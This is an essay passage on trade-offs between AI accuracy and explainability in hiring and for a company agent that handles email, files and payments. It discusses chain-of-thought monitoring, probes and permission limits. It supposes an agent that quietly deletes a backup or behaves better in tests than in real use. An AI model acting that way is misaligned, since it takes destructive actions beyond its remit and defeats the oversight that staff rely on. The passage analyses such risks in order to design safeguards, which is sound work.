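In the experiment, people valued explanations about as much when the system rarely made mistakes as when it often did. This fits Vredenburgh's view that people want explanations for more than correcting errors, although the experiment can't show why people valued them.

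In hiring, interpretability is worth some loss of accuracy, and the loss may be small if a published scorecard ranks the applicants, as in the loan example. The employer should also publish tests of how the whole system treats different groups, because patterns across thousands of rejections won't show up in a faithful explanation of a single one.

### An agent with wide permissions

Suppose a company lets an AI agent read its email, edit its files and pay its suppliers. Staff can check that the agent paid the right invoices, but they may not notice that it also deleted a backup, and they may be unable to restore it.

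Tests provide limited reassurance. An agent that completes 30,000 test actions without a disaster could still cause one almost every day if it takes 10,000 actions a day. It may also behave better in tests than in real use if it can tell them apart.

The company therefore has a strong reason to accept a somewhat less capable model if people or software can monitor its chain of thought. It also has reason to pay for interpretability tools such as probes, because the written reasoning may omit what a monitor is looking for. Chain-of-thought monitoring and interpretability tools are most useful before the agent acts, when someone can still block a payment or a deletion. Records of past incidents and of how often monitors miss bad behaviour would help the company decide how much to rely on them.

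Some ways of getting a model to disclose more reduce its accuracy too much to be worthwhile. In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), researchers gave models questions containing hints and explicitly told some of the models to disclose what had influenced their answers. The instruction increased disclosure, but accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7%, and the rate at which hints swayed the answers rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Results might differ for agents, but a company should measure the effect of such an instruction before relying on it.

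The company can also change how it uses the agent. If the agent can only draft payments for an employee to approve, and can edit only files with a protected backup, staff can check its work and undo most mistakes. The company then has less need to monitor the agent's reasoning and can give more weight to accuracy.
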